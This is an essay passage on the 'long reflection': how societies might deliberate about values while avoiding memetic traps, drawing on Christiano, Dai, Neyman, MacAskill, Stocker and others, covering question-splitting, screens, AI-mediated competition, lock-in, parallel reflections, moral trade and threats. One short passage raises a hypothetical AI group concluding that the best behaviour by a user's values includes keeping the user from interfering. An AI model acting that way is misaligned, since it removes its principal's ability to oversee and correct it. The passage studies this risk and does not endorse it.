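Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely someone choosing questions at random would be to think of it. If the probability is *p*, the complexity is −log *p*. Splitting a question usually produces less complex ones, because many different questions lead to the same small one. For example, "When did this event happen?" might come up when someone asks whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as it leaves out about five bits of information, or the answers to five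 yes-or-no questions. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition, and expects that researchers can find a better one.

Researchers could test whether the smallest questions are safe, which may be the closest published proposal to sending volunteers first. Christiano imagines a red team that deliberately searches for attacks. One person writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would write about 200,000 a year, and ten people would write two million. Because they would be looking for attacks, he thinks they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search would. He concludes that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack, and he would be surprised if that many contained one that worked on a careful person.

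He feels fairly safe at that level and unsafe at 10³⁰ questions, and he is unsure where attacks would start to appear between the two. Picking one item out of 100 million takes only about 27 yes-or-no choices. A value system and the arguments for it would contain far more information than that, so a group would have to split them into very small pieces.

In moral reflection, a group of readers could split up an argument for a doctrine. One reader might judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, with labels in place of most of their content. The group could then report on the whole argument without any member having considered the doctrine. Christiano has since written that this kind of splitting can't work on its own, though he still finds the general approach plausible.

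He also expects a group that works this way to lose some abilities. If no translator ever sees a whole sentence, the translation will be worse, and if the work is split finely enough, the group may recommend a dictionary instead of translating. He accepts this as long as the group can still learn what it needs from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that consulting experts raises the same problem. Showing an expert large pieces risks corrupting the expert, but showing only small pieces won't get the group all the information it needs. This closely resembles Neyman's conflict between exploration and trap avoidance.

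Value systems seem especially hard to judge in pieces. Suppose 300 people each read one page of Carlsmith's egoist novel. Probably none would become an egoist, but they also couldn't say whether the novel's picture of life was truer than an altruist's. They could check their pages for falsehoods, but Carlsmith already assumes the novel contains none.

A group can also go wrong even when all its members behave well. Christiano describes a group that first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best by those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the best behaviour by those values might include keeping the user from interfering. Similarly, readers might approve every step of a doctrine, and the group might endorse a trap that hadn't convinced any of them.

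One person could instead study a value system a little at a time over several months and stop if she felt drawn to it. Another of Christiano's examples suggests why this might fail. He imagines an agent that breaks down whenever it thinks of a certain phrase. Showing it the phrase one letter at a time doesn't help, because after enough letters it may guess the rest. Someone who had read a third of a doctrine might likewise work out the remainder, and might be even more attached to conclusions she had reached on her own.

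### Who judges the screen

Any screen would sometimes stop a good value system, and people would have no easy way of noticing. Mill objected to condemning an opinion as harmful without first hearing a full defence of it. A screen can't meet that condition, because hearing a full defence of a value system means considering it.

Letting each person choose her own screen could avoid part of Mill's objection, since nobody would be deciding for others. But people who are certain of their values would probably block all others, as Dai expects, and most other people would depend on whoever supplied their screens.

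Milton thought people should read everything, because only someone who had seen the attractions of vice and still refused it was truly good. That is good advice about ordinary vices and errors, but it assumes that readers can refuse what attracts them, and most people who consider a trap can't refuse it.

A society could at least measure how often its screen makes mistakes. It might give the screen only records from before 1750 and see if it passes the case against slavery. It could also release a small random sample of the blocked value systems to volunteers and observe the results. Both tests require someone to judge which value systems are good. This is easy for the case against slavery, because people today accept it. For value systems that nobody has considered yet, the auditors would have to rely on their own values, which after a few generations would be ones that earlier versions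 of the screen had let through.

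## Arranging the reflection so that mistakes stay limited

No screen will stop every trap, so a society could expect bad values to permanently capture some people and try to limit the damage. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed that it could start by protecting people's thinking from their rivalries.

### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano separates deliberation from competition. People deliberate when they work out what they want, learn from one another and resolve their disagreements. They compete when they race to build infrastructure, run political campaigns or fight wars. Competition pushes people towards whichever ideologies spread best, whereas deliberation should lead them to views they really believe. Christiano expects competition to speed up over the next century as AI systems take people's place in it, and he fears it will lead to a future nobody wanted.

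Christiano suggests "decoupling" deliberation from competition. Each person would have AI systems that earn money, defend her and build influence on her behalf. Meanwhile, she could take years to decide what she values, and then tell the AI systems how to use that influence. If they protected her well enough, her conclusions wouldn't depend on who was winning the competition. Christiano thinks the alternative, an agreement to stop competing until people have finished deliberating, is too ambitious to rely on. They would have to halt economic growth as well as war, because growth can give one side an advantage later.

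One commenter doubted that people could stay out of the competition, because an AI can act for its owner only if it knows what she wants, and in a strange enough conflict she may not know herself. The AI would then have to ask her, and she would have to deliberate at the pace of the conflict. The commenter expected such situations to be common, because rivals look for moves their opponents have never considered.

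Persuasion is a more basic difficulty because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People who deliberate need to hear each other's arguments, and company helps to keep them sane. But the same conversations let them mislead each other and play on each other's fears. Each person also has a reason to become more intelligent before the others do, and may hand decisions to an AI they don't trust in order to keep up. Christiano credits much of this analysis to Wei Dai and isn't sure that the problem has a clean solution.

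Two groups could agree not to manipulate each other, or they could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, so that a trap that captured one would not reach the other. But when they meet again, either group may have decided to exploit the other, and would probably hide it. Christiano suggests that they could show each other details of their history, or that each could join new communities built for the purpose, whose origins both sides trust. He doesn't mention that sharing histories could also spread the trap, since an honest history of a captured group might contain the arguments that captured it.

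Competition may also produce a winner before the deliberation is over. Two groups might be willing to promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows which will be stronger, but once the stronger one knows, it has less reason to promise this. Christiano thinks they could quickly make a minimal agreement, for example to avoid finding out who is ahead until they have settled more. Or the winner could simulate how the loser would have behaved if the loser had won, carefully enough that neither could tell whether it was the real winner, and the two could then negotiate while uncertain about this. He calls these ideas weird, but he worries less about this problem than about persuasion.

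### What people lose without competition

Christiano also admits that competition does some good by taking influence away from people who reason badly. He imagines someone who never bothers to think about what to do with her resources, and a community whose habits of thought lead it to insane conclusions. At present, both would tend to lose out to more careful people. If AI protected everyone's share, they would keep theirs however foolish they were, and others could only wait for them to start thinking more sensibly.

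The forum writer Larks used a similar argument in 2022 against the long reflection as a whole. A tribe that adopts self-destructive beliefs eventually fails to hunt well, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Larks thinks people who no longer face such tests will adopt ideas because they are fun to believe, or because believing them looks admirable. Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that it made as a result. Larks reads the proposal as hostile to economic growth, though MacAskill doesn't clearly say growth should stop. Without growth, people could gain resources only at each other's expense, and many would use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

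An obvious objection is that physical and commercial success don't reveal what is valuable. Larks answers that practical work trains people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome evidence, habits they can then apply to moral questions. This is plausible for habits of reasoning but weaker for values themselves, since societies that traded in slaves competed successfully for centuries. Competition seems better at removing false beliefs about the physical world than at removing bad aims.

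Dai is more pessimistic than Christiano about what people would do without this discipline. He suggests that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered, feared conquest or wanted the same living standards. If so, perhaps few people know how to deliberate well without such pressure. Standards might also drift at random, as fashions do, because people adopt some beliefs to show what kind of person they are. New technology can disturb standards too, as Dai thinks cable news and social media have done.

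Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's total potential value people will lose because they fail to deliberate correctly. Dai's own answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that people would lose 10% through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through "hard" ones. These figures measure the value lost rather than the probability that deliberation will fail, so a 20% loss could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything or a certain loss of one fifth.

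Christiano thinks competition might halve the losses from easy failures but would do little about most hard ones. On his figures, competition would therefore save about 5% of the future's value. He would have to weigh this against whatever people lose when competition determines what they believe, but he gives no figure for that loss.

Neither Dai nor Christiano calculated his estimate from a model. Much of their disagreement is about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai described people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he could not persuade them otherwise. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding becomes permanent on a wide scale. Most converts to the Unification Church left within two years, which gives his view some support. But those converts were free to leave, and a person with advanced AI might use it to make herself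 permanently unable to abandon a bad idea.

Christiano shares this concern. He thinks the easy failures would be harmful mainly because people could lock in a mistaken view. He would therefore restrict some binding commitments that AI might make possible, though he accepts that this is paternalistic. For example, a society might let people filter their messages but forbid filters they can't remove.

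This resembles Neyman's suggestion in *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* to design the reflection so that all ideas become much less viral. Neyman does not work the suggestion out, but a society can do this by helping people leave doctrines they have accepted, for example by banning irrevocable commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five bad doctrines would permanently capture 60% of the people who considered it. Someone who considered all five would have a 99% chance of capture. If the ban cut the figure for each doctrine to 6%, that chance would fall to 27%. Unlike screening, the ban also does not require officials to judge which doctrines are good.

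The ban would also frustrate people with good values. Someone who understands why cruelty is wrong may want to make sure she never becomes cruel, and the ban would stop her.

### Changing slowly and knowing when to stop

Christiano thinks that people should change slowly, even if technology could make them far more intelligent overnight. He most trusts moral change that involves many people talking, refining their norms, making small changes to their own nature and raising new generations. They could alter the traits they dislike one at a time, and study philosophy and psychology at each stage for clues about what to change next. The world around them might develop quickly while their own lives remained recognisable.

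Small steps make errors easier to notice and undo, but they can also add up to a large change that nobody chose. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what the previous one valued and never recovers the rest. After a hundred generations, only about 37% of the original values remain, though no generation saw much difference. To detect the change, people would have to compare their values with those of their distant ancestors as well as their parents. They would then have to decide whether the change was progress.

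Christiano had in mind at least ten years, and perhaps a generation, of deliberation by biological humans before anyone settles space, though he conceded that even this might be unrealistic. But he expects the time before settlement to feel extremely long to minds that think at the speed of computers.

By his estimate, each year of delay loses only about a billionth of the future's value, so a reflection of 10,000 years would lose 0.001% of that value and one of a million years would lose 0.1%. The risks during the wait could matter far more. If each year carried a 1 in 100,000 chance that a trap would take over the whole reflection, the chance of that happening within 10,000 years would be nearly 10%. People should therefore stop when another year of thought would probably do less to improve the outcome than to endanger it, and the loss from delay would hardly affect when that is.

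Nobody can measure that improvement or that danger, so a society would need a simpler rule. Luke Muehlhauser's *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023), which Aldred recommends, treats the question of when to stop in a section of its own. Each of the obvious rules has a weakness:

- If people set a date in advance, they may have to act in the middle of an unresolved argument.
- If they stop when a majority agrees, a sufficiently viral trap could produce the majority. Its followers would want to stop at once, before anyone changed their minds.
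- If they need nearly everyone's consent, a small group could prolong the reflection forever.

People may also stop reflecting for bad reasons. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Larks's essay, warns that people who feel lost among countless possibilities might impulsively lock in some set of values just to end the reflection. Felix Stocker raises the opposite worry in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asking why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to end it.

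Moral reflection may not need a single end point. Aldred quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that it could continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. There would then be no final vote that could make bad values permanent. But some decisions, such as who may settle which galaxies, would still be hard to reverse, and people would need a rule for when they had thought enough about each one.

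The renewable pauses and temporary constitutions in MacAskill's work on viatopia could help limit mistakes, because they give people repeated chances to repair bad rules early. A majority captured by bad values could still vote against renewal, or renew on terms that favoured its own doctrine. People would also need protection against gradual lock-in through longer and longer renewals.

### What people must settle first

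Stocker thinks the whole proposal fails because any of these arrangements would have to exist before the reflection could rely on it. People would have to end the danger of nuclear war before the reflection could safely begin, and they could probably do so only by creating a world government or letting one power control all nuclear weapons. Either would be the kind of decision the reflection was meant to examine. MacAskill also imagines that the participants might have enhanced their minds, but whether humans should do that is one of the main questions they would need to answer.

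Stocker also expects the reflection to be hard to sustain. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most people in them would give up benefits for descendants they would never meet. Some group might conclude that it would gain more by settling the galaxy first than by waiting, and others who expected this would have more reason to move early themselves. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. Aldred lists a 2021 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*, among the criticisms.

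Decoupling would partly address this. If AI systems competed for resources on people's behalf, people would gain less by breaking off the reflection. Christiano still expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space. A commenter had pointed out to him that ships sent out as fast as possible might never be able to communicate with each other again, which would make it hard for their passengers to deliberate together. If attackers have the advantage in space, rival groups might also destroy much of what they are fighting over. A society would need enough authority to prevent this, though perhaps much less than it would need to stop all growth for 10,000 years.

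Stocker also considers whether the reflection could be short. By one estimate, all the thinking that humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, while a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. If computation alone could answer moral questions, such a machine might finish within days, leaving little time for anyone to defect. Stocker replies that people could still make irreversible mistakes while building it. He also doubts that philosophy works this way, because great philosophers wrote in response to the problems of their own time. Speed would also be dangerous if traps exist, because the simulated thinkers could fall into one before anyone outside noticed.

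MacAskill accepts that a society can't keep everything open. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of their values. For example, the ban on irrevocable commitments would achieve little if the first majority captured by bad values could repeal it. The paradox isn't a contradiction, because a constitution can permanently protect free speech and still leave people free to change their minds about nearly everything else.

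But they can choose the wrong things to protect. MacAskill has suggested a norm of fairly free migration, partly because people's choices about where to live give some evidence of which societies are better. He has also suggested preventing any one culture from becoming powerful enough to dominate others, possibly by capping each country's population. Larks points out that these rules can conflict. A country at its cap would have to turn migrants away, and nobody could then learn how many people would have preferred to live there.

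Migration can also be a misleading measure of which society is better. Larks imagines a society that raises many children, most of whom later move to a slightly happier society that raises none. Anyone who counted migrants would rank the second society higher, although it could not survive without the first. If people had made this measure part of a permanent constitution, they would be unable to correct the error.

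It therefore seems wise to lock in as little as possible, and to prefer rules that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. Aldred proposes studying how people created the United States Constitution, the United Nations and several major treaties. The Constitution is a useful model because its own rules let people amend it, but not easily. However, none of these institutions has had to last more than a few centuries, and none has had to work for people who could edit their own minds.

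### Running many reflections at once

Stocker's last objection is that reflection may have no single answer to find. He cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought genuine goods can exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation, Sparta offered discipline and service, and no city could fully have had both. If this is right, one worldwide reflection would either go on forever or end with some people imposing their values on the rest.

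Running several separate reflections, which would not need to agree, would limit the damage from traps. Neyman describes an arrangement of this kind that he credits to MacAskill. Suppose a society has 100 promising designs for a reflection but can't tell which will work, so it runs each one in its own slice of the universe. Ten slices end up with good values and ninety end up in traps. If the slices can trade with each other, Neyman thinks the good values might be 90% satisfied across the whole universe.

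This would mean that a society could fail both of Neyman's goals for a reflection, with most of the population having considered a trap and few having become informed, and still achieve most of what people with good values would want. It would also need no screen or judge to identify the ten good slices, because each slice would bargain for whatever it had come to value.

This depends on the designs failing independently. If they do, and each of the 100 has a 10% chance of working, the probability that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000. But the designs might share a weakness. In the worst case, either all would work or none would, leaving a 90% chance that no slice had good values to bargain for. A trap could also spread between slices unless they stayed apart.

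Dividing the universe in advance is nearly irreversible. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could understand space settlement well enough to agree directly on a fair division. They might instead agree on a process for deciding later that leaves room for surprises. In 2024, Aldred looked for serious discussion of whether humanity should divide the reachable universe or combine everyone's preferences into one plan, and found almost none.

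### How trade could rescue the good values

In a moral trade, parties with different values make an exchange that improves the outcome by each party's values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Annie stops littering, Bob starts recycling, and both think the world has improved.

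Something similar could happen on a cosmic scale. If most people wanted a future that is pleasant in the ordinary sense, while a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority might take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy humanity can reach. Each side would then regard the future as close to the best possible, even if the minority had started with very little power.

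Neyman's figure makes sense if, for example, each trapped slice needs only a tenth of its resources to get everything it wants. The ninety trapped slices can then keep nine slices' worth between them and give up the other 81. The ten good slices would control 91% of the universe and would have to give very little in return, because the others would be giving up resources they had no use for.

Trade can also work if the same resources serve two sets of values at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such values "resource-compatible". For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

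A simple model, which is not Neyman's, gives a rough idea of how compatible the values would have to be to reach 90%. Suppose that, for each side, every slice of the universe is worth the same and total value is proportional to the number of slices. In a slice that serves both sides, the good values get 90% of what they could get from it, but the trapped values lose part of what they could get. In return, the trapped values share or take over slices that belonged to the good values.

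| What the trapped values lose in a shared slice | Slices that serve both sides | Good values satisfied across the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90% |
| 25% | 40 | 36% |
| 50% | 20 | 18% |
| 90% or more | No worthwhile trade | 10% |

(These figures give the good values the whole benefit of the trade and leave the trapped values exactly as well off as before.)

The trapped slices start with 90% of the universe, so in this model they will refuse any deal that gives them less than 90% of what they want. The good values can be 90% satisfied only if the two sides barely conflict. If the trapped values lose a quarter of what a slice could give them by sharing it, the good values are only 36% satisfied, which is still far better than the 10% they would have without trade.

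### When all sides want the same things

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that large gains from compromise are especially unlikely between values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. A person with such values always wants more resources and has none to spare. If two groups have different, very specific ideas of the best use of matter, a compromise will probably give neither much more than it would get by keeping its own share.

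Groups with similar values may even find it harder to trade than groups with different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who care most about worship but follow different gods, and a third who cares mainly about the environment. The two worshippers have more in common, but they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either of them could probably make a better trade with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

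Few people now hold insatiable values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. This could change in a long reflection. Careful thought might lead more people to such values, and very rich people who have met every ordinary need might turn to whatever they still want, such as galaxies as collector's items or ever more shrines to themselves. If one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, Moorhouse and MacAskill very roughly guess that one in a hundred people with insatiable wants would be altruists. Good values would then start from a share of about 1%, or less if some of those altruists were wrong about what is good.

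Slices caught in a trap may be unusually hard to trade with. A doctrine could spread widely partly by teaching its followers to value converts, and those followers would then want access to people's minds more than distant galaxies. The good slices could not offer that access without exposing their own members to the trap.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the same bargaining procedure could give very different results depending on when people use it. People who still lack many ordinary things may happily accept those and leave the rest of the universe to others, but once they are very rich they may want all of it. This favours an early agreement, as does Christiano's hope that people will promise each other respect before they know who is strongest. But in an early agreement, people would trade away most of the universe before working out what it was worth.

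### Refusals and threats

A captured group may also refuse to trade. Its members might believe that dealing with outsiders is forbidden, or that any compromise is a betrayal. If half of the trapped slices in the model refused, the good values could reach only about 50%, even if the other half lost just 10% by sharing. Still, the problem is limited, because refusal leaves the good slices no worse off than they would be without trade.

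Threats can leave people much worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, she will spend them on things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer never to have had to deal with her.

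A few threats could undo the benefits of a lot of trade, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose that trade leaves the good values 90% satisfied, but people use 1% of the universe to carry out threats. If each unit of the resulting suffering cancels ten units of good, the total falls to about 80%. If it cancels a hundred, the future is worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

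Separate reflections might make this danger worse. When people reflect carefully and publish what they care about most, blackmailers learn what to threaten. A captured slice may have no scruples about using that information, and Neyman's example has ninety such slices. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in much depth, and that writers avoid the subject partly because learning about it can make threats more likely.

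They conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy, since that could be enough to bring those views close to their ideal future. They think trade could bring about a mostly great future on every kind of moral view they consider except the insatiable ones, if nobody carried out threats, power was not too concentrated, and collective decisions did not rule out the best outcomes. A majority could rule out those outcomes by banning something that it cared little about but a minority valued enormously.

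All of this requires agreements that people can trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find bargains that nobody would think of today. But they see no guarantee that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A group that expected to gain by extortion would have a reason to oppose it. Aldred notes that an AI could in principle prove how it will behave by showing others its code, which no human can do. Yet in 2024 he found no work on how a country ahead in AI could convince others that it would keep a promise to share power.
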